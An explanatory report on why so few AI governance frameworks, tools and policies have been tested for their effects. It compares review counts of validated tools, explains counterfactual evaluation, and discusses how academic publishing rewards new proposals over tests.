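# Why so few AI governance frameworks are empirically tested

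## What counts as a governance framework and as a test of one

AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and professional bodies to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Over the past decade, ministries, standards bodies, universities and technology firms have produced hundreds of ethical principles, checklists, company policies and statutes for this purpose. "Governance framework" is a common name for any such document or procedure. These frameworks have little in common except their aim, which is to make developers and users who have one act differently from those who do not. Researchers can test whether a framework does this, much as they test whether a new curriculum improves reading, but nobody has done so for most AI frameworks.

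*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reserves "framework" for abstract guidance about what to aim at and why, and "tool" for a practical instrument for achieving those aims. Policy writing often uses "framework" more broadly, to cover guidance, tools, company policies, standards and laws. The broad sense is more useful for a question about testing, because statutes and checklists can both fail when people comply with them without changing anything that matters.

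### The kinds of framework

Principles are high-level statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, without a procedure for applying them. One example is the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Kuehnert and colleagues list among the guidelines that critics find too general to put into practice.

A tool puts values into practice. It may be a checklist, software that measures whether a model treats groups equally, or a documentation template. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that whoever creates a dataset for machine learning should answer a list of questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it, and which tasks it should not be used for. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

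A company policy binds at most the firm that writes it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The first version dates from September 2023. The company revises the policy often, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026.

A standard offers a common method that any organisation can adopt. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that gives organisations a shared vocabulary for governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act are compulsory. The Act classifies systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, according to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance.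 California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) was still discussing choices the state had to make to implement it.

These kinds of framework overlap, since a law can require a format similar to a template that researchers first proposed. *TEDI* (2025), a study of dataset documentation, reports that legal requirements to publish summaries of training data in a set format have grown stricter.

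### Testing a framework is not testing a model

In policy debate, "testing" usually refers to AI models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), for instance, calls on governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. Testers would give a model tasks and record what it can do and how it fails. A test of a framework examines a rule or procedure and the people who work under it. For Microsoft's proposal, it would examine whether a testing law leads developers to hold back or repair dangerous models they would otherwise have released, which could remain unknown even if the model tests were excellent.

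*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) draws the same distinction between evaluating what AI development produces and evaluating attempts to change how development happens. The two are easy to confuse in the case of fairness-testing software. An engineer uses the software to test a model. Testing the software itself as a framework would mean finding out whether teams that have it release fairer models than teams that don't.

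### From document to outcome

A framework has to pass through several stages before it does any good. Someone publishes it. An organisation adopts it, by choice or because the law requires it. Staff follow it. Their practice changes, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Finally, outcomes change, such as fewer people being harmed or wrongly refused a loan. Completed paperwork does not count as an outcome. The process can stop at any stage, and success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next.

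Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, similarly distinguish governance activity (policies, dashboards, committees, audit files) from governance value, meaning an improved ability to see problems, decide and correct. They treat reduced risk as a further step. To probe the NIST framework, they had a language model, GPT-5.5, answer as four kinds of employee at a consumer lender, across two AI systems and three difficult situations. A language model then scored the 120 answers. The simulated employees had little trouble turning the framework into activity, but whether that activity had governance value depended heavily on the employee's role. Plausible risk reduction was harder still to achieve. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict how real staff behave. Their results suggest where the framework may fall short for an organisation,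 but do not measure what any lender has done.

Most large-scale monitoring covers the early stages. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country-by-country assessment of government policy, looked mainly at whether a framework existed and how enforceable that type of framework was. Under the index's 2026 methodology, the second edition also assesses whether the framework has an implementing body, a plan, a cost estimate and arrangements for monitoring. The accompanying *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) treats implementation separately from the existence and quality of frameworks. This is a real improvement on counting documents, but it still does not show that anyone is better off.

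Different stages call for different studies. A usability study examines whether the intended users can and will use a tool, which bears on adoption. A compliance check examines whether those bound by a framework do what it requires. An effectiveness test examines whether using the framework causes the change in practice or outcomes that its authors intended. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's evaluation guidance for its departments, divides evaluations in a similar way. A process evaluation covers whether staff are implementing an intervention as planned and how well its design works, while an impact evaluation covers what changed, by how much, and how far evaluators can attribute the change to the intervention. The book counts regulation as an intervention, so under the government's own guidance an AI law is as suitable for evaluation as a spending programme.

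The literature on AI tools uses these words less carefully. Kuehnert and colleagues counted a tool as validated if its creators offered a hypothetical case study, an experiment, a pilot or a report of real use, although these are very different grounds for confidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which describes a procedure for outside assessors and a pilot on two real systems, uses "effectiveness" to cover diagnosing problems and suggesting solutions as well as improving practice. A pilot can show that a procedure diagnoses problems well without showing that anyone fixed them.

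### Efficacy, effectiveness and the counterfactual

Berman and colleagues also borrow the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness from medicine and education. Efficacy is the extent to which an intervention produces the desired result in ideal experimental settings, which they summarize for responsible AI (RAI) as "can the RAI tool work?" Effectiveness is the extent to which researchers can establish a causal link between the intervention and the desired result in a given context of use, which they summarize as whether the tool has an impact when people use it.

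Their example is a laboratory session in which participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with a software toolkit. This may be quite good evidence of the toolkit's usability, since the computer and the data can closely resemble those at work. But it is poor evidence of effectiveness, because people build AI systems together and the session leaves out the collaborators, including the manager who must agree to spend time on the tool.

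Internal validity is the degree to which a study's design justifies the claim that the framework, and not something else, produced the result. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for people, firms and countries outside the study. Tight laboratory control tends to raise internal validity and lower external validity, while a long study in working companies tends to do the reverse.

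Every effectiveness test must estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the framework. Nobody can observe this directly, because a company cannot both adopt a policy and not adopt it in the same year. The consultancy SQW, in *Maradona, the Magenta Book and the counterfactual*, gives the example of a business that grows after receiving advice from a support programme. The business might have grown anyway, either by another route or because of market conditions. Comparing the business before and after the advice would wrongly attribute all of its growth to the programme.

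The cleanest test is a randomised trial, in which researchers use a lottery to decide who receives the framework. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the framework had an effect. In a quasi-experiment, researchers instead use existing differences, such as two cities adopting the same rule in different years, and compare how outcomes changed in each over the same period. The estimate depends on the assumption that outcomes in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

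### One documentation template, from adoption to outcome

Suppose a lender builds its own credit-scoring models and adopts a datasheet template. Whoever prepares a dataset must record where it came from, which groups of borrowers it under-represents and what it should not be used for. Management hopes that its modelling teams will then avoid unsuitable data, and that the lender will turn away fewer creditworthy people.

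| Stage | Kind of study | What researchers would measure at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Usability study | Time per datasheet, questions that staff misread, willingness to keep using it |
| Following | Compliance check | Share of datasets with a complete datasheet, and accuracy of a sample against the data |
| Practice | Effectiveness test | Share of unsuitable datasets that teams drop or repair, with and without the template |
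| Outcomes | Effectiveness test | Share of creditworthy applicants rejected, with and without the template |

Gebru and colleagues tested the usability of their datasheet questions by filling in datasheets for two well-known datasets, then giving the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues improved the form by spreading them through the document. They also reported that researchers had begun to publish datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them internally, and concluded that datasheets had "already begun to increase transparency and accountability". This uptake is some evidence of greater transparency, since a published datasheet is itself a disclosure, but it does not by itself show greater accountability.

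Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) checked compliance with a similar template in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. They examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data that suggests a standard "dataset card" to its users. Only 30.9 percent had a card with any content. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent of the cards had all five recommended sections filled in, but the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up just 2.1 percent of the text. The card is a recommendation, so leaving it empty breaks no rule. The researchers counted a section as complete if they found a matching heading with text beneath it, which doesn't show whether the text is true. To check that, the lender would need to compare a sample of its datasheets with the data.

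Now suppose the lender passes both. Staff find the template clear, and nearly every dataset has an accurate datasheet. Each year an independent panel re-examines past loan applications, and it finds that teams using the template wrongly rejected 8 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in the year before its introduction and 6 in the year after. This looks like a success. But teams that had not yet received the template also went from 8 to 6, because the lender had bought better income data for everyone. The estimated effect is the change among users minus the change among non-users:

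(6 − 8) − (6 − 8) = 0

If the other teams had improved only to 7.5, the same subtraction would give −1.5, or three fewer wrongful rejections for every 200 creditworthy applicants. This would be a randomised trial if the lender had chosen the early teams by lottery. If the early teams had volunteered, it would be a quasi-experiment, and the volunteers might already have been improving faster. Laboratory studies can isolate an earlier step. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) randomly gave datasheets to some engineers and not others to see who noticed ethical problems. But noticing a problem in a practice exercise does not show that lending decisions would change.

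Accurate datasheets can have no effect if practitioners don't read them or can't act on them. Berman and colleagues recommend writing down a theory of change, the causal steps by which a tool is supposed to achieve its goal, and they sketch one for dataset documentation. If creators record the relevant characteristics of a dataset, and practitioners review that record before choosing the data, then teams will train models only on data that suit the task. The lender's usability study and compliance check both concern the recording, not whether practitioners review the record. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, reports that many practitioners only glance at existing documentation before asking a colleague, and that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance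 outcomes is limited. Even a practitioner at the lender who reads the datasheet carefully may have no alternative dataset, or no authority to delay the model.

A finding of no effect in the effectiveness test would be hard to interpret without the other studies. If half the datasheets were blank, the result would show that the lender's policy had failed, but not whether a template that staff completed would have worked.

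## How many frameworks exist and how many have been evaluated

Nobody has a complete count of AI governance frameworks. Researchers have compiled inventories since at least 2019, but some list statements of principle while others list tools, and the lists overlap. Tested frameworks are even harder to count because reviewers disagree about what a test is. The available figures show that far more frameworks exist than have been tested, but they do not support a single estimate of the percentage tested.

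### Counting the frameworks

In the best-known early inventory, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. By April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, had analysed more than 160. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) reports that only ten of these included practical enforcement mechanisms.

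Critics complained that developers could not act on such general documents, and companies, universities and governments began to produce tools for applying them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps one of the largest catalogues of these tools. It listed 703 in March 2024, when Kijewski and colleagues consulted it. By 17 July 2025 it listed 938, a third more, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). The catalogue includes software, checklists, training courses and standards, as well as 24 "trust marks", which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet set criteria.

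The tools most often aim at transparency, followed by fairness and robustness. Papademas and colleagues found few that deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and fewer training materials than software or procedures. The trust marks mostly apply late in a system's life, when developers are validating or monitoring it, and their organisers promise benefits such as lower risk or better quality. The researchers counted how often organisers promise each benefit, but did not examine whether users obtain it or how many of the 938 tools anyone has tested.

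*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a scoping review of the medical literature up to February 2026, found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on AI in patient care. Only 11.4 percent achieved what the reviewers call methodological rigour. To qualify, a framework had to require developers to validate a model on independent data from outside the development set, and to consider the design of the study that produced those data. The 11.4 percent therefore doesn't show how many frameworks have been tested, because a framework could qualify without anyone having checked whether hospitals that follow it end up with safer AI.

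Adding these totals would count many frameworks more than once. The two main reviews of how tools are evaluated, by Berman and colleagues and by Kuehnert and colleagues, both drew on earlier surveys by Morley and colleagues and by Ayling and Chapman, as did Kijewski and colleagues. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, found tools on every inhabited continent and concluded that their exact number is still hard to establish.

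### Tools with any evidence behind them

Kuehnert and colleagues come closest to giving an overall rate of evaluation. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic literature, for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI risk management", and kept the top 100 papers for each. This gave them 1,313 different papers, to which they added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. They dropped the many papers about using AI for some other purpose, such as auditing a company's accounts, which left 416. They then kept only tools that offered a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and that made reasonably clear who should use them or at what stage of development, which left 226 tools.

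Of these 226 tools, 82 (36.3 percent) came with some evidence of validation. The paper lists 151 as having none, but this must be a slip, since 82 and 151 add up to 233. The 63.7 percent printed beside it corresponds to 144 tools, which is also 226 minus 82.

The validation rate of about one in three overstates how many frameworks have been tested for their effects, because "validation" also covers invented case studies and tests of whether software runs as intended. Model cards, a widely used template for describing an AI model's purpose and performance, counted as validated because of two hypothetical cases. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that later research found that the template's emphasis on measures of accuracy can lead people to overlook harms that arise when others use the model. The hypothetical cases had not exposed this weakness.

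The strongest validation they mention is a pilot in real use. They give three examples but no total, and their tables sort the 82 tools by user and stage of development, not by type of evidence. One of the three, the trial of datasheets with product teams, tested usability rather than effectiveness, so counting pilots would not show how many tools have been tested for effectiveness.

The 36.3 percent could also be too low because Kuehnert and colleagues looked for validation in each tool's own documentation. They acknowledge that outsiders have since studied some of the tools they classed as unvalidated, but suspect that few organisations would look for such studies. This is plausible for a busy product team, but it is a hypothesis about adopters' behaviour, and the later studies still matter to anyone asking what researchers know.

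The labelling is also somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled a subset of the material and agreed closely on which stage and which users a tool addressed. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, were 0.883 and 0.824. They do not report a score for the validation label, which arguably requires more judgement than the other two.

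Most of the validated tools are also for technical staff. Of the 82, 78 percent are for developers, 18.3 percent for organisational leaders, and 9.8 percent for the communities an AI system affects. Only two, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, cover every stage from the first proposal to monitoring after release. The proportions are uneven partly because few tools exist for leaders and communities, validated or not. An executive deciding whether a project should go ahead therefore has few validated tools to choose from.

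### What the evaluations examined

Berman and colleagues studied fewer tools but looked more closely at what evaluators had done. Between October and December 2022 they gathered tools from five earlier reviews and from a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a collection of computing research. This produced a list of 243. They removed 98, for the following reasons:

| Reason for exclusion | Tools removed |
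|---|---|
| Technical method that practitioners could not use directly | 35 |
| High-level framework, set of principles or guideline | 17 |
| Conceptual proposal | 15 |
| Information service, such as a website listing resources | 14 |
| Organisation offering services | 6 |
| Obsolete or impossible to find online | 5 |
| No stated connection with responsible AI | 4 |
| Available only under a commercial licence | 2 |

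The researchers chose 27 of the remaining 145 tools, with 37 associated publications, for close reading. They wanted variety in the type of tool, the kind of organisation behind it and the stage of development it served. Ten of the 27 are software toolkits, six are documentation templates or similar aids to transparency, and five are workshop guides or playbooks. Because the sample was not random, percentages from the 27 tools do not generalise to the other 118, let alone to the whole OECD catalogue. The researchers also tried to choose widely adopted tools, although they found no evidence of use for seven. If popular tools attract more research, the 27 may have been evaluated more than a random sample would have been.

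Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative studies of usability. Nine publications reported workshops, and seven used worked examples, which are demonstrations of the tool on a sample problem. Interviews, focus groups and sessions in which people think aloud as they use a tool were also common. In three publications, the developers described their experience with their own tool. The researchers' list of evaluation activities has no category for randomised trials or quasi-experiments.

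Usability studies can find serious faults. In one study, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did using only the tool being tested. It would make little sense to run an expensive trial of that tool's effect on companies before fixing it. But even a successful evaluation may not show whether a tool does any good, and Berman and colleagues identify several reasons for this in how evaluators set up their studies.

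Evaluators often recruited participants through their own professional networks. In four publications, all the participants came from the large technology firm where the evaluators worked, and in some other studies they were mainly computer science students. People who volunteer for such a study may care more about AI ethics than the engineers who would have to use the tool. If so, the results would make the tool look better than it is.

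The tasks were also simpler than real work, although evaluators called them realistic. Participants often worked alone, exploring a public dataset that researchers have used many times, such as one drawn from the 1994 US census. In one study, participants acted as the decision-maker for a team and received a notebook containing a colleague's analysis. This setup reflected the fact that people build AI in teams, but it left out most of what makes teamwork difficult.

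A third difficulty is that evaluators commonly judged a tool's success by how well it fitted into existing work, with little training and little extra code. Yet many of these tools exist because their creators think existing work habits are inadequate. A workshop guide that makes a team stop and reconsider a product will take time, and a study that rewards speed may rate it poorly for the delay it was designed to cause. One of the 37 publications recognised this conflict when it compared an automated tool with an interactive one. It found that automation made users more efficient, but warned that users who explored less might also understand less.

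Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two studied what they called the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Another asserted that a workshop guide had societal impact because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth warned that the measures used in user studies capture only part of what makes a project succeed. So at most two set out to examine effectiveness in any sense, and studies in a classroom or pilot workshops can't show whether a company later released a less harmful product.

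### Evidence from health care

In medicine, where regulators and doctors are used to asking for trials, Kijewski and colleagues examined whether anyone had validated practical approaches to ethical AI and whether the impact of these approaches was known. They searched in early 2023 and found 4,284 documents, of which 17 met their criteria. All 17 were reviews, eight on health and nine on AI in general, and each covered between 6 and 121 approaches. The reviews used more than 46 terms for these approaches and rarely defined the terms.

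One of the 17 reviews, by Lehoux and colleagues (2023), found that none of the tools it covered came with an explanation of how their creators had ensured validity, reliability and relevance, or with information about how usable they were in the real world. Another, by Goirand, Austin and Clay-Williams (2021), found that fewer than a third of approaches directly addressed how to evaluate whether an organisation had implemented them successfully. This doesn't show how many approaches have been evaluated, because an approach could include instructions for measuring success without anyone having measured it, and someone could evaluate an approach that has no such instructions.

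Kijewski and colleagues' review is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than its sweeping phrases suggest, and it gives no overall percentage. It is more useful on the consequences of the gap. Kijewski and colleagues list four obstacles to adoption: the lack of evaluation mechanisms and measures of success, the skill that many approaches demand, poor guidance, and low awareness. If they are right, untested tools may remain unused partly because nobody can show that they work, and tools that few people use are hard to test in practice.

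### Faults in published tools

Kaye and Dixon give reason to doubt that the tools are sound by design, which makes the lack of testing matter more. They compared the measurement methods in tools that governments and international organisations publish or promote with the scholarly literature on those methods. More than 38 percent of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had already found problematic for assessing AI systems. The measures concern fairness and explainability, and the problem is often that people apply a method made for one setting to another where it doesn't fit.

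At least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue had the same fault. Only some tool publishers had carried out quality checks, and those checks did not always follow a recognised international standard. Kaye and Dixon noticed this inconsistency during their research but did not set out to measure it, so they give no rate.

Their 38 percent includes tools that only mention a doubtful measure in passing as well as tools that rely on one, and the researchers did not observe organisations using the tools, so the figure does not estimate how many tools fail. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that an official publisher has checked the measures in its tools. A company that takes a fairness measure from a government's toolkit could reasonably believe that its model is fair, even if the measure was never suitable for that model. The toolkit could then do more harm than having none, because it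 would give the company a reason to stop looking for problems.

### How the share falls as the definition tightens

The two main reviews suggest very different levels of testing, largely because they address different questions. The table lists their results from the loosest definition of a test to the strictest.

| What counts as a test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any validation by the tool's creators, including invented cases and code tests | 82 of 226 tools (36.3 percent) | Kuehnert and colleagues |
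| A pilot in real use | Three examples, no total | Kuehnert and colleagues |
| Direct discussion of effectiveness | 4 of 37 publications (11 percent) | Berman and colleagues |
| A study of "initial effectiveness" | 2 of 37 publications (5 percent) | Berman and colleagues |
| A randomised trial or quasi-experiment | No such category among the evaluation activities | Berman and colleagues |

The first two rows cover tools and the rest cover publications, several of which may discuss the same tool, so the rows do not form a single series. Berman and colleagues also looked only at publications about tools they had selected. The rows therefore do not show that exactly 5 percent of AI governance tools have been tested for effectiveness, or that none has undergone a trial.

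Most of the apparent evidence no longer counts if a test must involve someone other than the tool's creators and check for a change in what people do. The claim that a third of tools are validated and the claim that almost none have been shown to work may therefore describe the same literature.

Both reviews are also becoming dated. Berman and colleagues finished their search in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and Kuehnert and colleagues published in early 2025. The OECD's catalogue gained hundreds of entries between December 2022 and July 2025. The reviews' rates could be too high or too low for the newer tools, depending on whether testing has kept up with the number of new tools.

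### Frameworks outside the reviews

Neither review measures how often principles, company policies or laws are tested. Berman and colleagues removed 17 high-level frameworks because practitioners would have to turn them into procedures before using them. Kuehnert and colleagues left out abstract principles and general recommendations, such as a statement that organisations should consider fairness, as well as works meant for governments or policymakers. These exclusions were reasonable for reviews of practical tools, but they mean that neither percentage covers the documents that first prompted complaints about untested AI ethics, including most of the kind that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted.

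Principles may be tested less often than tools, because a principle such as "AI should be fair" specifies no action. A researcher who wants to test it has to choose a procedure first, and the result will depend on that choice. But a researcher can also show people a code of ethics and see whether they decide differently, as McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did with a professional code for computing. A few experiments of this kind show that testing is possible, but they are not enough to estimate what share of principles has been tested.

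AlgorithmWatch's count of documents with enforcement mechanisms does not fill this gap either, because a guideline may have an enforcement mechanism and still be untested. The review by Lehoux and colleagues comes closer, since it included sets of principles that had clear operational explanations, but it was about health.

The exclusions can also leave out good evidence. Economists and sociologists who study the effects of an AI law are unlikely to call the law a responsible AI tool. Neither review was designed to include studies like those of New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The two reviews are therefore a sound basis for saying that creators of practical tools rarely publish effectiveness tests, but not for saying the same of AI governance as a whole. Judging that requires looking at laws and company commitments one at a time.

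### Evaluations that nobody published

Companies may also test their tools without publishing the results. Berman and colleagues, who all worked in industry research when they wrote, accept that this could be true of the tools they studied. They say such evaluations might exist in internal reports and monitoring dashboards. This possibility is serious because 15 of their 27 tools came from industry. A large technology company can also observe its own engineers for months, which outside researchers seldom get permission to do, so the best evidence could well be private.

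Berman and colleagues reply that only public documents can help outsiders decide which tools to adopt or recommend. A hospital choosing a checklist, or a ministry that wants to include one in its guidance, cannot use a study that a company keeps private.

This reply is convincing about adopters, but it does not show how much testing takes place. If companies have run many sound tests in private, the main problem is disclosure, and requiring them to publish could close much of the gap quickly. If they have run few, the requirement would produce very little. The public record is only weak evidence that they have run few. The evaluations that companies did publish were mostly about usability, and a firm that wants others to adopt its free toolkit has an obvious motive to publish proof that it works. But the same firm might withhold a study that revealed unfair models in its own products, even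 if the toolkit had worked well in finding them.

Private evidence may also measure compliance rather than effectiveness. A monitoring dashboard might show that 90 percent of teams had completed a fairness checklist, which is useful to know but doesn't test whether the checklist works. Even published tests can be hard to find, because Berman and colleagues knew of no central repository for evaluations of responsible AI tools. In education, the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse has for years collected studies of curricula and teaching programmes and rated how far readers can trust them.

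## How academic publishing favours new proposals

Many AI governance frameworks first appear in academic papers, and researchers build careers by publishing papers that others cite. A paper that proposes a framework can be published and cited before anyone finds out whether the framework changes anything. A test takes longer, needs help from outside organisations and may show that the framework doesn't work. It is unclear how much these incentives contribute to the shortage of tests. There is fairly good evidence about what reviewers ask for, at least in one field, but the other suggested causes are only plausible.

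### From idea to citation

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) shows how a framework paper can be structured. It first argues that existing instruments, such as the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework, often lack enforceable controls across an AI system's life cycle. It then proposes a "triple gate" of three checks that a system must pass at each stage, from data collection to monitoring after release. The checks cover performance and safety, legal and procedural duties, and carbon and water use.

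To show what is new about the triple gate, Catapang compares it with the AI Act, the NIST framework and an earlier method called Ethics by Design for AI. The comparison covers five features, including numerical thresholds for action and adaptability to new kinds of AI. Only the triple gate has numerical thresholds that trigger action at every stage. None of the five is an effect on developers or users, so the comparison requires no data from any organisation. The paper includes a protocol for testing the gates, but no results.

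Researchers could test a framework before submitting the paper, reviewers could ask for a test, or someone else could run one after publication. Researchers often recommend testing as later work instead of doing it before they submit. Of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues studied, four said in their limitations or future-work sections that evaluations should go on to measure effectiveness in practice.

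An untested framework can still collect citations once it is published, including from later papers that list it among existing frameworks. Berman and colleagues even treated more than 20 citations as one sign that a tool had been adopted, because developers don't publish figures such as monthly users. Thirteen of the 27 tools they examined met that standard, while eight showed evidence of adoption in industry. Citations are a reasonable substitute when better data are missing, but they may show only that other researchers have read about the tool.

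### A review that ends in another framework

Some papers report that the field lacks validation and then add another unvalidated framework. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) is a clear example. It reviews 130 studies and describes the field as "procedurally mature but scientifically immature". It reports a severe shortage of prospective validation, in which researchers decide what to measure and then follow a framework in use. It also reports little proof that frameworks reduce harm and few long-term tests of whether safeguards last.

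They then propose SAGE-X, a framework for deciding whether a developer may release an advanced AI model. It scores the developer from 0 to 100 on foresight about risks (F), justification of safeguards (J) and monitoring after release (M), and combines the scores into a Moral Check Index:

MCI = G × (0.35F + 0.35J + 0.30M)

G is 1 if the model breached no critical safety limit in testing, and 0 if it breached any. The developer may release the model only if G is 1 and the index is at least 80. Multiplying by G is sensible because in an ordinary weighted average, excellent paperwork could make up for a dangerous model.

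The only application in the paper is an illustrative audit card with scores of 82, 88 and 79:

1 × (0.35 × 82 + 0.35 × 88 + 0.30 × 79) = 83.2

The card passes, but it describes no named model or company. Amin and colleagues report no pilot, user study or comparison with another procedure. The example shows how to calculate the index, but not whether developers who use it release safer models. In their limitations section, they mention the choice of weights, the limits of adversarial testing and the burden on small companies, but not the lack of a trial.

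Even a small pilot might have exposed a problem with one of the thresholds. SAGE-X requires hazard forecasts with a Brier score of 0.25 or less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A team that answered "50 percent" to every question would get the same score whatever happened:

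(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

The team would meet the standard without showing that it can forecast. The paper also gives staff filling in the card two different minimum scores for justification, 80 in one table and 75 in another.

The conclusion does call for a suitable test, which would compare incidents and harm to users between systems with release gates like SAGE-X's and similar systems that developers only monitor after release. The table compares what the paper needed with what such a study would probably need. The paper does not cost the study, so the right-hand column is inferred from the study's design.

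| Input | Proposing SAGE-X | Testing release gates in the field |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three university researchers | Researchers, plus engineers and compliance staff at several developers |
| Data | Published studies from five databases | Comparable incident and harm records from both groups |
| Permission | None needed from developers | Agreement to block releases that fail, and to share records |
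| Money | No specific grant | Staff time at each site and a budget for collecting data |
| Time | Long enough to review the literature and write | Long enough for incidents to occur in both groups |
| Main risk | Another paper proposes something similar first | The gates make no measurable difference |

Amin and colleagues also state that "forensic analysis" shows a near-zero correlation between governance paperwork and safety outcomes. This would be an important result if they had measured it. A correlation needs pairs of numbers, such as the amount of paperwork (x) and the rate of harmful incidents (y) for each of a set of organisations. The usual coefficient is:

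r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A correlation between paperwork and incidents is close to zero when organisations with more paperwork show no linear tendency to have more or fewer incidents. The paper gives no paired figures for the two, no coefficient and no sample size. It sorts the studies' findings by theme, which does not produce a correlation. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main finding, because if most studies record only whether organisations completed procedures, there are few outcome data to calculate a correlation from. The correlation is unknown and could be zero or large.

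The review's counts also need caution. The text reports 4,286 records from the database searches, but the table of searches adds up to 589. The paper attributes the exclusion of 388 studies to their subject in one place and to their quality scores in another. The selection criteria allowed legal analyses, framework designs and other reviews, so the 130 "empirical" studies could include any of these. The review's conclusion that validation is missing agrees with what Berman and colleagues found in a different set of papers, but the review adds less independent support than its size suggests.

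Amin and colleagues list 118 of the 388 exclusions as "conceptual blueprints lacking empirical validation". Based on the evidence in the paper, SAGE-X would also fit that description.

### The usability trap

Reviewers sometimes insist on evidence that doesn't show whether a proposal works. Olsen, a researcher on user-interface software, called this the "usability trap". As Berman and colleagues summarise it, usability experiments rest on assumptions and practical limits that fit poorly with complex systems, yet researchers believe they must run one, "however flawed", to get published. Olsen proposed that researchers first decide what they want to claim about particular users, tasks and situations, and then choose a method that could support that claim.

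Greenberg and Buxton (2008) give the fullest account of how this pressure works in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, which covers human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and especially the field's leading conference, CHI. For 2008, CHI advised people submitting a new design that they would probably want to test its effectiveness. It also warned that reviewers often reject papers because they doubt the validity of the work rather than its contribution. Barkhuus and Rode analysed 24 years of CHI papers and found that almost all accepted papers had come to include an evaluation. In the more recent of these papers, about 70 percent of evaluations were quantitative usability studies and about 25 percent were qualitative.

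Greenberg and Buxton argue that researchers choose a method that reviewers like and then look for a question to fit it. Often without realising it, they also set up a situation that suits their new design. The result is an "existence proof", which shows that the design beats an older one in at least one case. This is weak evidence, because a designer is very likely to find such a case. Researchers would get stronger evidence by trying to make the design fail.

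They also report that reviewers judge case studies and field studies more strictly than laboratory experiments. Suppose a researcher with a new fairness checklist can either watch 12 volunteers use it for an hour each or follow four product teams for a year. Either study would give her one paper, but the first is fairly clearly the safer choice because it will almost certainly produce something to report. In the second, one team might drop out and the other three might release the same products they would have released anyway. Reviewers could then reasonably object that three teams are too few to show anything.

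Greenberg and Buxton base much of this account on their own experience on conference committees, about five decades between them. They were well placed to observe reviewing, but they did not count reviewers' decisions, and they were writing about interface design well before most AI governance tools existed. Their account is still relevant because some of these tools appear at the same conferences, and small usability studies dominate Berman and colleagues' sample, as one would expect if the pressure had continued.

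The same pattern could have other causes. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools, describe tight budgets and difficulty getting access to practitioners at work. The people who evaluate a tool are often those who developed it, so evaluation and development draw on the same money and time. Several evaluators said social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic had compromised their study designs. Reviewers' preferences probably make laboratory studies more attractive, but many researchers might have chosen them anyway because they could afford nothing else.

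### What publication figures can show

Some frameworks are published without any user study, which the usability trap can't explain. Some fields accept a conceptual argument as a contribution in its own right, and most research on AI governance inside organisations has been conceptual. In one set of 68 articles from 2010 to 2021, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and three were empirical. The search left out medical databases, where trials are more common, and the selection favoured widely cited work. The set also ends before the release of ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed.

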